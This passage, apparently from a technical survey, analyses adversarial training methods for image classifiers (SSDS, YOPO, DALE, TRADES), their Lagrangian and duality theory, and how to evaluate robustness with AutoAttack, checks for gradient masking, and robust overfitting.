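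This difference affects how to interpret the convergence experiment. Esfandiari and colleagues trained a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the perturbation of one image. Its budget multiplier fell from 1 to 0 by about epoch 180, and its ℓ∞ norm settled at 0.026, below the budget of 0.03. Individual pixels kept changing until about epoch 300. Under the literal schedule, the multiplier could hardly have still been changing at epoch 180, so the slower decay seems more likely. In that case, vanishing step sizes alone do not explain why the perturbation stopped changing.

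When the multiplier is zero and there is unused budget, the optimality conditions require the loss gradient with respect to the perturbation to be zero. This can happen at a maximum inside the perturbation set, but the gradient is also close to zero for an image that the network classifies very confidently. The observed convergence therefore does not prove that SSDS found the worst perturbation.

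Some perturbations in the training set exceeded the budget during training, but most ended within it, many of them well inside. The way SSDS computes the pull of v may have contributed to this. For a perturbation of (0.03, 0.01), the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the first coordinate, so its gradient is (1, 0). SSDS instead uses the sign vector (1, 1), the gradient of the ℓ1 norm, which pulls every pixel's perturbation towards zero. With v = 1 and the initial settings, this pull alone changes a pixel's perturbation by 0.02 per epoch, two thirds of the budget, so a value of 0.01 would become −0.01.

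Esfandiari and colleagues also removed λ from the update of v. They report that this works in practice whether or not the loss constraint is active, but they do not prove that the modified dynamics are stable.

The largest departure is that Esfandiari and colleagues projected the perturbations back into the budget to compare SSDS with other methods on equal terms. They called the result SSDS-p. (The projection applies to λ in the printed algorithm but to the perturbations in the text.) After projection, h(u) is never positive, so the budget multiplier v can never rise. It no longer enforces the budget, but acts as a temporary penalty that slows the growth of perturbations early in training. The accuracy results for SSDS-p therefore give little evidence about whether the multipliers can control the perturbations by themselves.

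In the abstract of the journal version (*Neural Networks*, July 2021), Esfandiari and colleagues claim convergence under the convexity and concavity assumptions for budgets in any ℓp norm with p between 1 and infinity. They rely on experiments for deep networks.

### Accuracy and training time

The main comparison used a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Esfandiari and colleagues compared SSDS-p with SGDA and with PGD training that takes seven attack steps per weight update:

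| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 85.70% | 54.90% | 44.90% | 1,269 |
| SGDA | 81.97% | 80.40% | 44.32% | – |
| SSDS-p | 82.91% | 81.21% | 45.89% | 291 |

SSDS-p was about one percentage point more accurate than PGD training under the 20-step attack and about three points less accurate on clean images. Its 26-point lead under FGSM mostly shows that FGSM is a poor test of this network, since the PGD attack found far more errors. Each epoch took 4.4 times as long with PGD training, roughly in line with its eight forward-backward passes per weight update, compared with two for SSDS.

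But total training time also depends on the number of epochs. SSDS takes one attack step per image per epoch, so it needs seven epochs to give an image as many steps as PGD does in one. The VGG19 perturbation took 300 epochs to settle. If the wide residual network needed as many, training it with SSDS would take about 24 hours, enough time for 69 epochs of PGD. SSDS is faster overall only if it needs fewer than 4.4 times as many epochs as PGD to reach the same accuracy.

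SGDA came within 1.6 percentage points of SSDS-p on clean images and under both attacks, so most of the robustness comes from storing the perturbations and updating them once per epoch, not from the multipliers. Esfandiari and colleagues attribute the small advantage of SSDS-p to better exploration. The perturbations quickly reached the edge of the budget in SGDA but grew gradually in SSDS-p, spending more time at smaller sizes. The initial penalty from v would have this effect. But the comparison gives only one accuracy figure per attack and doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so the advantage may partly be chance.

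Esfandiari and colleagues also used SSDS-p and SGDA to attack the trained networks, by fixing the weights and updating only the perturbation and, for SSDS-p, its multiplier. The network trained with SSDS-p was 53.53% accurate under the SSDS-p attack, 49.18% under the SGDA attack and 45.89% under PGD. For the network trained with SGDA, the accuracies were 51.64%, 48.58% and 44.32%, in the same order. The multiplier made the attack weaker, at least with these settings. A method can still train a fairly robust network with a weak attack, because the stored perturbations improve over many epochs.

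The experiments also covered CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, and SVHN, a set of street-level photos of house numbers. Besides PGD training, the comparisons included Free training, TRADES (which adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images) and YOPO.

### Reusing part of the backward pass

"You Only Propagate Once" (YOPO) reduces the computation needed for the attack by using the network's layered structure. It treats training as an optimal control problem, with layers as the time steps. Each layer's equation is a constraint, and its multiplier is the gradient signal that backpropagation passes to that layer. The perturbation enters only through the first layer, so YOPO computes the signal at that layer's output with one full backward pass, then holds it fixed for several attack steps that need only the first layer.

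The signal becomes less accurate as the perturbation moves. Suppose the first layer computes z = u² and the rest of the network gives the loss −(z − 1)², so the loss is largest at u = 1. Starting from u = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the signal at the first layer is 1.5. Three steps with this signal held fixed lead to u = 1.10, past the maximum, while recomputing it at each step leads to u = 0.92. More steps per backward pass save more computation but increase this error, so the signal needs regular updates.

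*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) provides convergence guarantees for this approach. YOPO reduces the computation in each attack step, while SSDS reduces the number of steps taken before each weight update. YOPO attaches its multipliers to the network's internal calculations, so they are useful even when the budget is an ℓ∞ box and projection is trivial.

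## Multipliers as distributions over perturbations

PGD training and SSDS both train on one perturbation of each image at a time. In the per-example epigraph form, the multipliers instead make up a probability distribution q over all the perturbations of an example. Robey and colleagues built dual adversarial learning (DALE) on this distribution. DALE draws perturbations at random, trains on the loss they cause, and uses a multiplier that adapts during training to limit the loss on unperturbed images.

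### The largest loss as a best average

Robey and colleagues extend the epigraph result for a finite list of candidate perturbations to a whole ball, where q becomes a density:

max over u of L(w, x + u, y) = sup over q of ∫ q(u) L(w, x + u, y) du

Here q is non-negative and integrates to 1. The "sup" is a limit that the average can approach but may not reach. If the loss is continuous, perturbations close to the worst one cause almost the same loss, so concentrating q around it brings the average as close to the maximum as we like.

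As in the finite case, the right-hand side is linear in q for fixed weights, even for a deep network. If one density has an expected loss of 0.5 and another has 1.5, an equal mixture of the two has an expected loss of 1, however irregular the loss is as a function of u. Because of this linearity, the maximization over q has no local maxima below the global one.

The search is still impractical, because the unknown is now a function on the whole ball. A CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 coordinates, so even splitting each coordinate's range in half would divide the ball into about 10⁹²⁵ cells, each with its own value of q.

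A density also cannot put all its weight on one perturbation, because a single point has no volume. If only one perturbation attains the maximum, every density has a lower expected loss. Robey and colleagues write "max" where only the supremum is guaranteed, and conclude that training does not need to find worst-case perturbations. This is true only of the exact worst case. If the expected loss is within 0.01 of the maximum, at least 90% of the draws have a loss within 0.1 of it, so sampling from a nearly optimal q usually finds nearly worst-case perturbations.

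### The part of the loss above a threshold

Robey and colleagues obtain a formula for q by limiting how concentrated it may be, which they do by bounding the integral of q². With a multiplier γ/2 on this bound and a multiplier μ on the condition that q integrates to 1, the problem separates into one small maximisation for each perturbation:

maximise q(u)L(u) − (γ/2)q(u)² − μq(u) over q(u) ≥ 0

Setting the derivative to zero gives q(u) = (L(u) − μ)/γ where the loss exceeds μ, and q(u) = 0 elsewhere. In short,

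q(u) = [L(u) − μ]₊ / γ

The density q is thus proportional to the part of the loss above a threshold μ, and the scale γ makes q integrate to 1. Raising μ concentrates q on the worst perturbations and makes γ smaller.

Suppose an image has one pixel, the budget is 1, and the loss is 1 + u. The loss rises linearly from 0 at u = −1 to 2 at u = 1. For a threshold μ between 0 and 2, the expected loss is (4 + μ)/3.

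| Distribution | Scale γ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | – | 1.00 |
| μ = 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| μ = 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| μ = 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.93 |
| μ approaches 2 | approaches 0 | approaches 2 |

The formula never reaches the maximum of 2 while γ is positive. The same is true of any continuous loss that varies over the ball, because a threshold below the maximum always admits some perturbations whose loss is below the maximum. Robey and colleagues present the formula as an exact solution of the original maximisation. However, their proof assumes that an optimal density exists and takes the bound on concentration from that density, and this example has no optimal density. The formula exactly solves the problem with a fixed bound on concentration, whose value approaches the robust loss as the bound is relaxed.

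### What DALE samples

DALE sets the threshold μ to 0, which makes q proportional to the loss itself, because nobody knows the right μ and γ for a given image in advance, and a density that is zero over most of the ball is hard to sample from. Robey and colleagues call this q an over-smoothed version of the optimal distribution. In the one-pixel example, it lowers the expected loss from 2 to 1.33. Training with exact samples from this q would therefore minimise a lower bound on the robust loss, a problem that the claimed equivalence with adversarial training does not cover.

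The shortfall can be much worse for images. If m and s² are the mean and variance of the loss under uniform noise, then the expected loss under q ∝ L is

m + s²/m

With one pixel, m = 1 and s² = 1/3, which gives 1.33. If there are instead 3,072 pixels and the loss is 1 plus the average of their perturbations, the loss still ranges from 0 to 2. But random changes to so many pixels nearly cancel, so the variance is only about 0.0001 and the expected loss is 1.0001. Exact samples would be almost the same as random noise, which gave little protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it.

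In practice, DALE's sampler finds much stronger perturbations than this, because it behaves almost like PGD. It uses a Langevin method, which repeatedly moves uphill on the logarithm of the density and adds noise:

u ← project( u + η sign( ∇_u ln L + √(2ηT) ξ ) )

Here η is the step size, ξ is random noise from a Laplace distribution and T is a temperature. (The paper's listing of the algorithm leaves out the sign and adds the noise directly to u.) In standard Langevin sampling, the walk settles into a density proportional to L^(1/T), which is q ∝ L at T = 1 and concentrates on the largest losses at lower temperatures. With T = 0.01, the expected loss in the one-pixel example is 1.98.

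For CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues set the noise coefficient √(2ηT) to 0.0001, about 0.3% of the perturbation budget of 8/255. They do not give the step size η, but if it was 2/255, as in their PGD baseline, the temperature T was below one millionth. With that step size, sampling at T = 1 would have required a coefficient of about 0.125, four times the budget. They found that robust accuracy fell when they raised the coefficient above 0.0001, so the tuned sampler was far from the distribution that motivated it. At T = 0, the signed step is exactly a PGD step, because taking the logarithm of the loss does not change the sign of its gradient.

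The theory of the sampler does not close this gap, because it guarantees convergence to the intended distribution only for log-concave densities, which have a single peak. But Mądry and colleagues used restarts and found many separate maxima of the loss around one image.

Holding the samples fixed during the weight step is a further approximation. Suppose the loss is w + u, which is the one-pixel loss when w = 1. With the samples fixed, each one gives a slope of 1 in w. But the expected loss under q ∝ L is w + 1/(3w), which has a slope of 2/3 at w = 1, because raising w makes the density flatter. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the attack fixed only when the attack maximises the same objective, and the density with μ = 0 does not maximise it.

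### A limit on the clean loss

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Robey and colleagues state how much of this they are willing to accept as a constraint:

min over w of the average robust loss, subject to average clean loss ≤ C

With the clean-loss multiplier ν ≥ 0, the dual problem is

max over ν ≥ 0 of min over w of { average robust loss + ν (average clean loss − C) }

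For example, let the clean loss be w² and the robust loss 2(w − 1)² + 2, which is never below the clean loss. With no limit on the clean loss, the robust loss is smallest at w = 1, where it is 2 and the clean loss is 1. A limit of C = 0.25 on the clean loss lowers w to 0.5 and raises the robust loss to 2.5. The multiplier there is ν = 2, so loosening the limit by 0.01 lowers the robust loss by about 0.02.

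Fixing ν = 2 and minimising the weighted sum of the two losses gives the same weight, w = 0.5. In a convex problem like this one, any classifier found with the constraint can also be found with a fixed penalty. But the constraint lets a user choose a clean loss directly, without knowing which penalty produces it.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, uses a fixed penalty. As *Robust Alignment* (2026) explains, it separates the error under attack into the error on clean inputs and a boundary error, which comes from the perturbation. In the form given in *SORA*, it minimises

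L(w, x, y) + β max over u of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + u) )

where f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the probabilities change under the perturbation. If they change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is β = 6, with a 10-step PGD attack that maximises the KL term.

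The KL term does not use the correct label. A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a KL term of zero, so only the clean loss makes it learn the classes. MART, a follow-up to TRADES, trains on perturbed examples throughout and adds the KL term only for misclassified ones.

DALE's CIFAR-10 experiments also use KL for the robust loss and cross-entropy for the clean loss. Dividing the TRADES objective by 6 gives the KL term plus one sixth of the clean loss, so TRADES has almost the same objective as DALE with ν fixed at 0.17.

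### How far the dual can be from the true problem

Robey and colleagues bound the difference between P, the optimal value of the constrained problem on the whole population, and D, the value of the dual on N training examples. The bound adapts a result from *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), by Chamon and Ribeiro. Its assumptions are:

- The loss is bounded, convex in the network's output, and changes by at most M per unit of change in that output.
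- For any weighted average of two networks' outputs, some single network matches it to within κ on every input.
- Some network has a clean loss below C − Mκ.
- With high probability, the average clean and robust losses on the training set are within ζ of their population values, for all weights at once.

Under these conditions, with high probability,

|P − D| ≤ (1 + ν₁)Mκ + (1 + ν₂)ζ

The first term comes from the limited flexibility of the network and the second from the limited data. ν₁ is the multiplier of a convex version of the problem with a slightly tighter limit, and ν₂ is the larger of the multipliers for the training set and for a convex version of the population problem. The published bound omits the factor 1 + ν₁ on Mκ because one step of the proof drops a term. With M = 1, κ = 0.01, ζ = 0.05 and both multipliers equal to 0.5, the bound is 0.09.

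A strict limit on the clean loss weakens the guarantee by allowing larger multipliers. If some network has zero clean loss and a robust loss of 4, the population multiplier is at most 4/C, which is 5 for C = 0.8 and 40 for C = 0.1. M can also be large for cross-entropy, because the slope of −ln p has magnitude 1/p. If a network can give the correct class a probability as low as 0.001, M is 1,000.

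The result also covers the clean loss, which must be at most C + ζ for at least one set of weights that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal ν. Other minimisers may break the limit. Suppose that only two networks are available and C = 0.8:

| Network | Clean loss | Robust loss | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 − 0.3ν |
| B | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 + 0.3ν |

Only A satisfies the limit, so the true optimum is 3. The dual is largest at ν = 2, where both networks have a Lagrangian of 2.4, so the duality gap is 0.6 and the dual does not distinguish A from B. If a third network could output the average of A's and B's probabilities, its clean loss would be at most 0.8 and its robust loss at most 2.4, and the gap would close. This is why the bound requires a flexible family of networks.

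All of this assumes exact inner maxima and a global minimum over the weights. The theorem therefore describes the problem that DALE approximates, and does not guarantee the result of a training run.

### The training loop

DALE starts with ν = 0 and repeats the following steps:

1. For each image in a batch, take several noisy gradient steps on the perturbation u, projecting back into the budget each time.
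2. Move the weights against the gradient of the robust loss at x + u plus ν times the clean loss at x.
3. Replace ν by [ν + η_d (average clean loss − C)]₊, where η_d is the step size for ν.

While the clean loss is above the limit, ν grows and the weight step gives more importance to clean images. Once the loss falls below the limit, ν shrinks. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, ν rose at the start of training, which brought the clean loss under the limit after several epochs, and ν then declined.

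For CIFAR-10 they used η_d = 0.001, a tenth of the initial learning rate for the weights. One update raises ν by only 0.001 if the clean loss is 1 above the limit. They trained for 200 epochs so that ν could settle before the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 150. The baselines reached almost the same accuracy with 120 epochs.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison used a ResNet-18 network, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack for testing.

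| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% | 28 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% | 422 |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% | 314 |
| DALE, C = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% | 421 |
| DALE, C = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% | 423 |
| DALE, C = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 421 |

With a limit of 0.8, DALE was more accurate than PGD training by 1.2 percentage points on clean images and 2.0 points under attack, and it took about as long per epoch as TRADES. The paper's table of different limits gives a different clean accuracy for this setting, 83.8%. A limit of 0.7 gave 85.3% clean and 50.3% under attack, so the overall result does not depend on which figure is right. The differences were smaller on MNIST, where accuracy under a 10-step attack was 94.5% for DALE, 94.0% for TRADES and 93.1% for PGD training.

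The limit controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness across a wide range, although the results do not change perfectly smoothly. With a strict limit of C = 0.1 on the clean cross-entropy, DALE kept 93.0% accuracy on clean images but only 1.5% under attack. At C = 0.3, the figures were 88.7% and 31.2%. The best limit depends on the network. A larger network, ResNet-50, was most robust at C = 0.6, with 52.0% accuracy under attack, and became less accurate and less robust when the limit rose to 1.1.

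DALE needed fewer attack steps than PGD training. With three steps it reached 50.2% accuracy under the 20-step test attack, compared with 41.5% for PGD training with three steps and 48.1% with ten. DALE also used a KL loss instead of cross-entropy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the random noise.

These accuracies are probably too high, because Robey and colleagues did not test against AutoAttack. For a different CIFAR-10 method at the same budget, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. DALE and its competitors differ by only one or two points, so a stronger attack could change their ranking.

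### How much the adaptive multiplier contributes

To test the adaptive multiplier, Robey and colleagues ran DALE with ν fixed at ten values from 0.1 to 1. The table compares some of these runs with adaptive ones.

| DALE setting | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, C = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Adaptive, C = 0.6 | 85.6% | 49.0% |
| Adaptive, C = 0.7 | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| Adaptive, C = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
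| Fixed, ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed, ν = 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| Fixed, ν = 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed, ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

They conclude that DALE's robustness relies on adapting ν, since no fixed value reached 50% accuracy under attack. The table only weakly supports this. The run with ν = 0.1 was more accurate than the adaptive runs with C = 0.5 and C = 0.6, both on clean images and under attack. Compared with the C = 0.7 run, it was 1.1 points more accurate on clean images and 0.8 points less accurate under attack, which looks like a different point on a similar trade-off.

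Robey and colleagues also did not try fixed multipliers below 0.1, although robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 49.5% as ν fell from 1 to 0.1. A fixed multiplier of 0.05 might have matched the more robust adaptive runs. The paper does not report variation between repeated runs either, so differences of less than a percentage point may be due to chance.

The comparison with TRADES suggests that most of DALE's advantage in clean accuracy comes from something other than an adaptive multiplier. TRADES has nearly the same objective as DALE with ν = 0.17, yet its clean accuracy was 80.7%, while DALE reached 86.4% with ν = 0.1 and 86.8% with ν = 0.2. Their robust accuracies were almost equal. One candidate explanation for the difference of about six points is the scale of the objective, which is six times as large in TRADES. If the learning rate and weight decay are the same, the larger scale makes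 the steps on the loss longer and the weight decay relatively weaker.

The adaptive multiplier is therefore more useful for setting a target than for raising accuracy. The target is also indirect, because C limits the cross-entropy, while most users care about the error rate. Other methods have not removed the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes as significant and attributes mainly to misclassified and low-confidence examples.

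### Whether the final weights satisfy the limit

In the example with two networks, updating ν never settles on A. When ν is below 2, the weight step picks B, which breaks the limit, so ν rises. Once ν passes 2, the weight step picks A and ν falls again. Training may therefore return either network, depending on when it stops. Choosing between them with equal probability for each prediction would give an average clean loss of exactly 0.8. Earlier guarantees for non-convex problems rely on this kind of randomisation, which requires storing many versions of the network.

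Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, observed such cycles on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They required a network's predictions to change little when a person's recorded gender or race changes. Even after accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations they examined.

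They prove that the violations are small when the family of networks is flexible enough. At the optimal multipliers, every set of weights that minimises the Lagrangian has constraint values close to those of the best solution of the corresponding convex problem. With the other constants fixed, the distance is at most proportional to √κ, so reducing the guaranteed violation by a factor of 10 requires a network that approximates the ideal function 100 times more closely.

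This improves on the result for DALE, which covers only one of the minimisers, but it needs stronger assumptions, namely that the objective is strongly convex and smooth in the network's output. The exact robust loss is a maximum and may not be smooth, so the theorem does not directly apply to DALE.

The convergence result covers the iterate whose multipliers give the highest dual value, so it also does not show that the last iterate of a training run is safe. Chamon and Ribeiro's earlier proof shows why the guarantee is only approximate. Suppose each weight minimisation has an error of at most τ and the multipliers have step size η. An update is then guaranteed to move the multipliers closer to their optimal values only if the dual value is more than τ + ηS/2 below its maximum, where S depends on the size of the possible violations. Within that margin, the multipliers can keep moving around.

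In practice, the last iterate on COMPAS was about as accurate and fair as a random choice among the training iterates, and larger networks reduced the biggest violations by up to a factor of 10. But the experiment used a two-layer network on tabular data, with no adversarial attack.

*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) instead uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a multiple of the squared violation to the usual term. In the two-network example, if the ordinary multiplier is zero and the squared term has weight 20, A's value stays at 3 and B's becomes 1.8 + 20 × 0.3² = 3.6. A is now the minimiser, and the dual value equals the true optimum of 3.

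Boero and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero under mild continuity and compactness conditions, even for non-convex problems. They also prove that the weights satisfy the constraints in the limit if the multipliers approach the dual optimum and the error in each minimisation over the weights shrinks to zero. The second condition is hard to meet for a deep network, because the error is measured relative to the global minimum.

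Their experiment again used COMPAS. The multipliers oscillated less with the augmented Lagrangian than with the ordinary one, much as adding t²/2 damped the rotation of t and λ in SSDS. With the last iterate of the ordinary method, changing a person's gender changed 7.6% of the predictions; the augmented version reduced this to 1.5%. Randomly selecting among the ordinary iterates gave accuracy and fairness similar to the augmented version's, so the main practical gain is that a user needs only one network.

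*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) deals with the error in the weight minimisation in a different setting, where one network learns to predict the minimiser of a Lagrangian and a second learns to produce the multipliers. The analysis must account for the first network's prediction errors, which can grow when the second produces multipliers unlike those used in training. DALE has a related problem because it changes ν before the weights have fully adjusted to the previous value.

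## Testing whether the trained classifier is robust

A low robust loss at the end of training is weak evidence that a classifier is robust, because the training attack gives only a lower bound on the true robust loss, and only for the training images.

Tests on new images can also overstate robustness. The true robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. When an attack fails on an image, another perturbation might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Certification gives a lower bound. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tests an MNIST network for which the two bounds are close. The network's developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks lowered this to 93.96%, and a verifier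 had proved at least 93.32%, so the true value lies between the last two figures.

### A test procedure

A careful test has five steps:

1. Fix the norm, the budget and the test images, and measure clean accuracy.
2. Run PGD with many steps and several restarts, and check that adding more of either no longer lowers the accuracy.
3. Run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks.
4. Design an attack for this particular defence and run it.
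5. Certify as many images as possible.

An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under every attack. Steps 2 to 4 follow a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises as adaptive attacks, diverse attacks and a check that the attacks have converged.

The outcome of a comparison can depend on the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* compared N-FGSM, a single-step method with added noise, with 10-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. At the smallest budget, N-FGSM scored 22.68% under AutoAttack and PGD training scored 23.78%. At the largest budget, N-FGSM fell to 0.00% and PGD training fell to 4.13%.

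The number of test images limits the precision of the measured accuracy. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images and 1.4 points with 1,000. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation, and its accuracies were about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results.

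Step 4 is necessary because AutoAttack uses the same settings for every classifier, and an attacker who knows the defence may do better. For example, a classifier that answers at random has noisy gradients, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each attack step. They reduced the accuracy of one randomised defence from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. If a network rounds its values, the gradient is zero, but the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients.

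Step 5 usually works only for networks trained with certification in mind.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It consists of:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy;
- APGD on a rescaled margin, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also for nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the network's scores and uses no gradients.

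APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and reduces it when progress slows, so that it explores the perturbation set with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. It then continues from the best perturbation found so far.

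The rescaled margin is called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form, with f for the scores of the classes, it is

DLR = −(f_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, this is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published papers. For all but one network, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts.

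Using several kinds of attack matters because any one of them can fail badly. On one network with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced the accuracy to 20.44% and AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

### Gradient masking

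A classifier masks its gradients when they fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. This happens in the running example if we multiply the weights by 100 to get (60, 80). Every answer stays the same, and a perturbation of length just over 2 still flips the answer for x = (2, 1). But the clean margin is now 200, so the gradient of the logistic loss has a length of about 10⁻⁸⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD that starts from the clean input never moves, so the input looks robust even with a budget of 3. The negative margin avoids this problem because its gradient is −(60, 80), which points straight at the decision boundary.

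Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD on the cross-entropy loss, but only 41.16% under APGD on the targeted DLR loss. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before the attack also made PGD on the cross-entropy loss much more effective.

Several results should make a tester suspect masking:

- A single-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one.
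- A black-box attack, which has no access to the network's gradients, does more damage than a white-box attack, which does.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or restarts.
- Accuracy stays above chance when the budget is large enough to turn every image grey.

*Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, screens for masking before its main tests. One of its checks applies a threshold of 0.15 to the difference between white-box and black-box results.

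### How Feature Scatter's accuracy fell

Feature Scatter (Zhang and Wang, 2019) trains on perturbations chosen, without using the labels, to move a batch's internal features away from their clean values. In Esfandiari and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, it was by far the most accurate method under 20-step PGD, at 70.50%. Its reported accuracy was 60.6% under a 100-step attack on the margin, and Croce and Hein measured 36.64% under AutoAttack.

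| Attack on Feature Scatter | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.98% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 64.42% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 48.96% |
| FAB, targeted | 38.48% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 37.29% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% |

Square Attack lowered the network's accuracy by 5 points more than APGD on the cross-entropy did, although it used no gradients. A 15-point threshold on this difference would not have flagged the network. Replacing the cross-entropy with the DLR loss in APGD lowered the accuracy by 15 points, and targeting each wrong class lowered it by another 12. APGD on the cross-entropy had therefore missed most of the adversarial examples.

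The network kept some robustness, since an ordinary network's accuracy drops to 0% under AutoAttack. But it ranked below the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 44.04% accuracy, only 3 percentage points below its reported figure.

Testing with more attack steps could also have raised doubts about Feature Scatter's robustness. On street-view digits, Esfandiari and colleagues found that going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, while SSDS-p's accuracy fell only from 61.39% to 61.33%.

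### The gap between FGSM and PGD for SSDS-p

On CIFAR-10, SSDS-p was 81.21% accurate under FGSM and 45.89% under 20-step PGD, a gap of 35 percentage points. The gap for the PGD-trained network was 10 points. FGSM lowered SSDS-p's accuracy by less than 2 points compared with clean images, so the gradient at a clean image seems to be a poor guide to the perturbations that fool this network.

Esfandiari and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on an ordinarily trained network and applied them to SSDS-p. These transferred perturbations reduced its accuracy to 74.37%, which is lower than its accuracy under FGSM. A TRADES network was instead less accurate under FGSM (61.06%) than under the transferred perturbations (66.97%). The difference suggests that the loss of SSDS-p curves sharply near clean images, so single-step attacks miss adversarial examples.

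The gap does not prove that the accuracy under PGD is also misleading. White-box PGD was much stronger than the transferred attacks, and accuracy under it stayed between 45.6% and 47.4% as the number of steps increased from 10 to 100. Accuracy was 46.40% under a 100-step attack on the margin.

It doesn't show that the multipliers caused the masking either, since SGDA, which has no multipliers, had a gap of 36 points. The FGSM attack may also have been weak in some of these experiments. It lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 by only about 4 points, from 47.96% to 43.66%, and ordinary training does not usually give such resistance. An ordinarily trained WideResNet fell from 74.00% to 10.75%.

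SSDS and DALE appear to have no published AutoAttack results. Their papers report none, and neither method is in RobustBench's tables of downloadable networks. Under AutoAttack, the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of TRADES each scored about 3 points below their reported accuracy. A similar drop would put SSDS-p near 43% and the most robust ResNet-18 trained with DALE near 49%, but the drop for Feature Scatter was much larger.

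### Robust overfitting

Even if the attack used in training were perfect, the classifier would still perform differently on training images and new ones. In robust overfitting, the robust loss keeps falling on the training set while it rises on test images. Robey and colleagues observed this with PGD training in their experiments.

Suppose the average robust loss is (w − 2)² on the training set and (w − 1)² on the whole population. Gradient descent on the training loss, starting from w = 0, lowers both losses until w = 1. After that, the training loss keeps falling but the population loss rises. At w = 2, which minimizes the training loss, the population loss is 1, the same as at w = 0.

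Solving the min-max problem more exactly can therefore make the classifier worse. Early stopping helps by leaving the outer minimisation unfinished. A saddle-point method that runs until its variables converge loses this protection against overfitting unless something else provides it.

Solving the inner maximisation more exactly makes the training loss a better estimate of the true robust loss on the training images and can prevent the collapse of single-step training, but it adds no information about other images. The choice of inner objective may still matter, since BETA-AT, whose attacker maximises the negative margin, showed almost no robust overfitting. More training data addresses robust overfitting directly, by bringing the training loss closer to the population loss.

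### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) accepts only deterministic networks that have generally non-zero gradients and do not run an optimisation loop to make a prediction, because defences without these properties often just make gradient attacks harder. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks.

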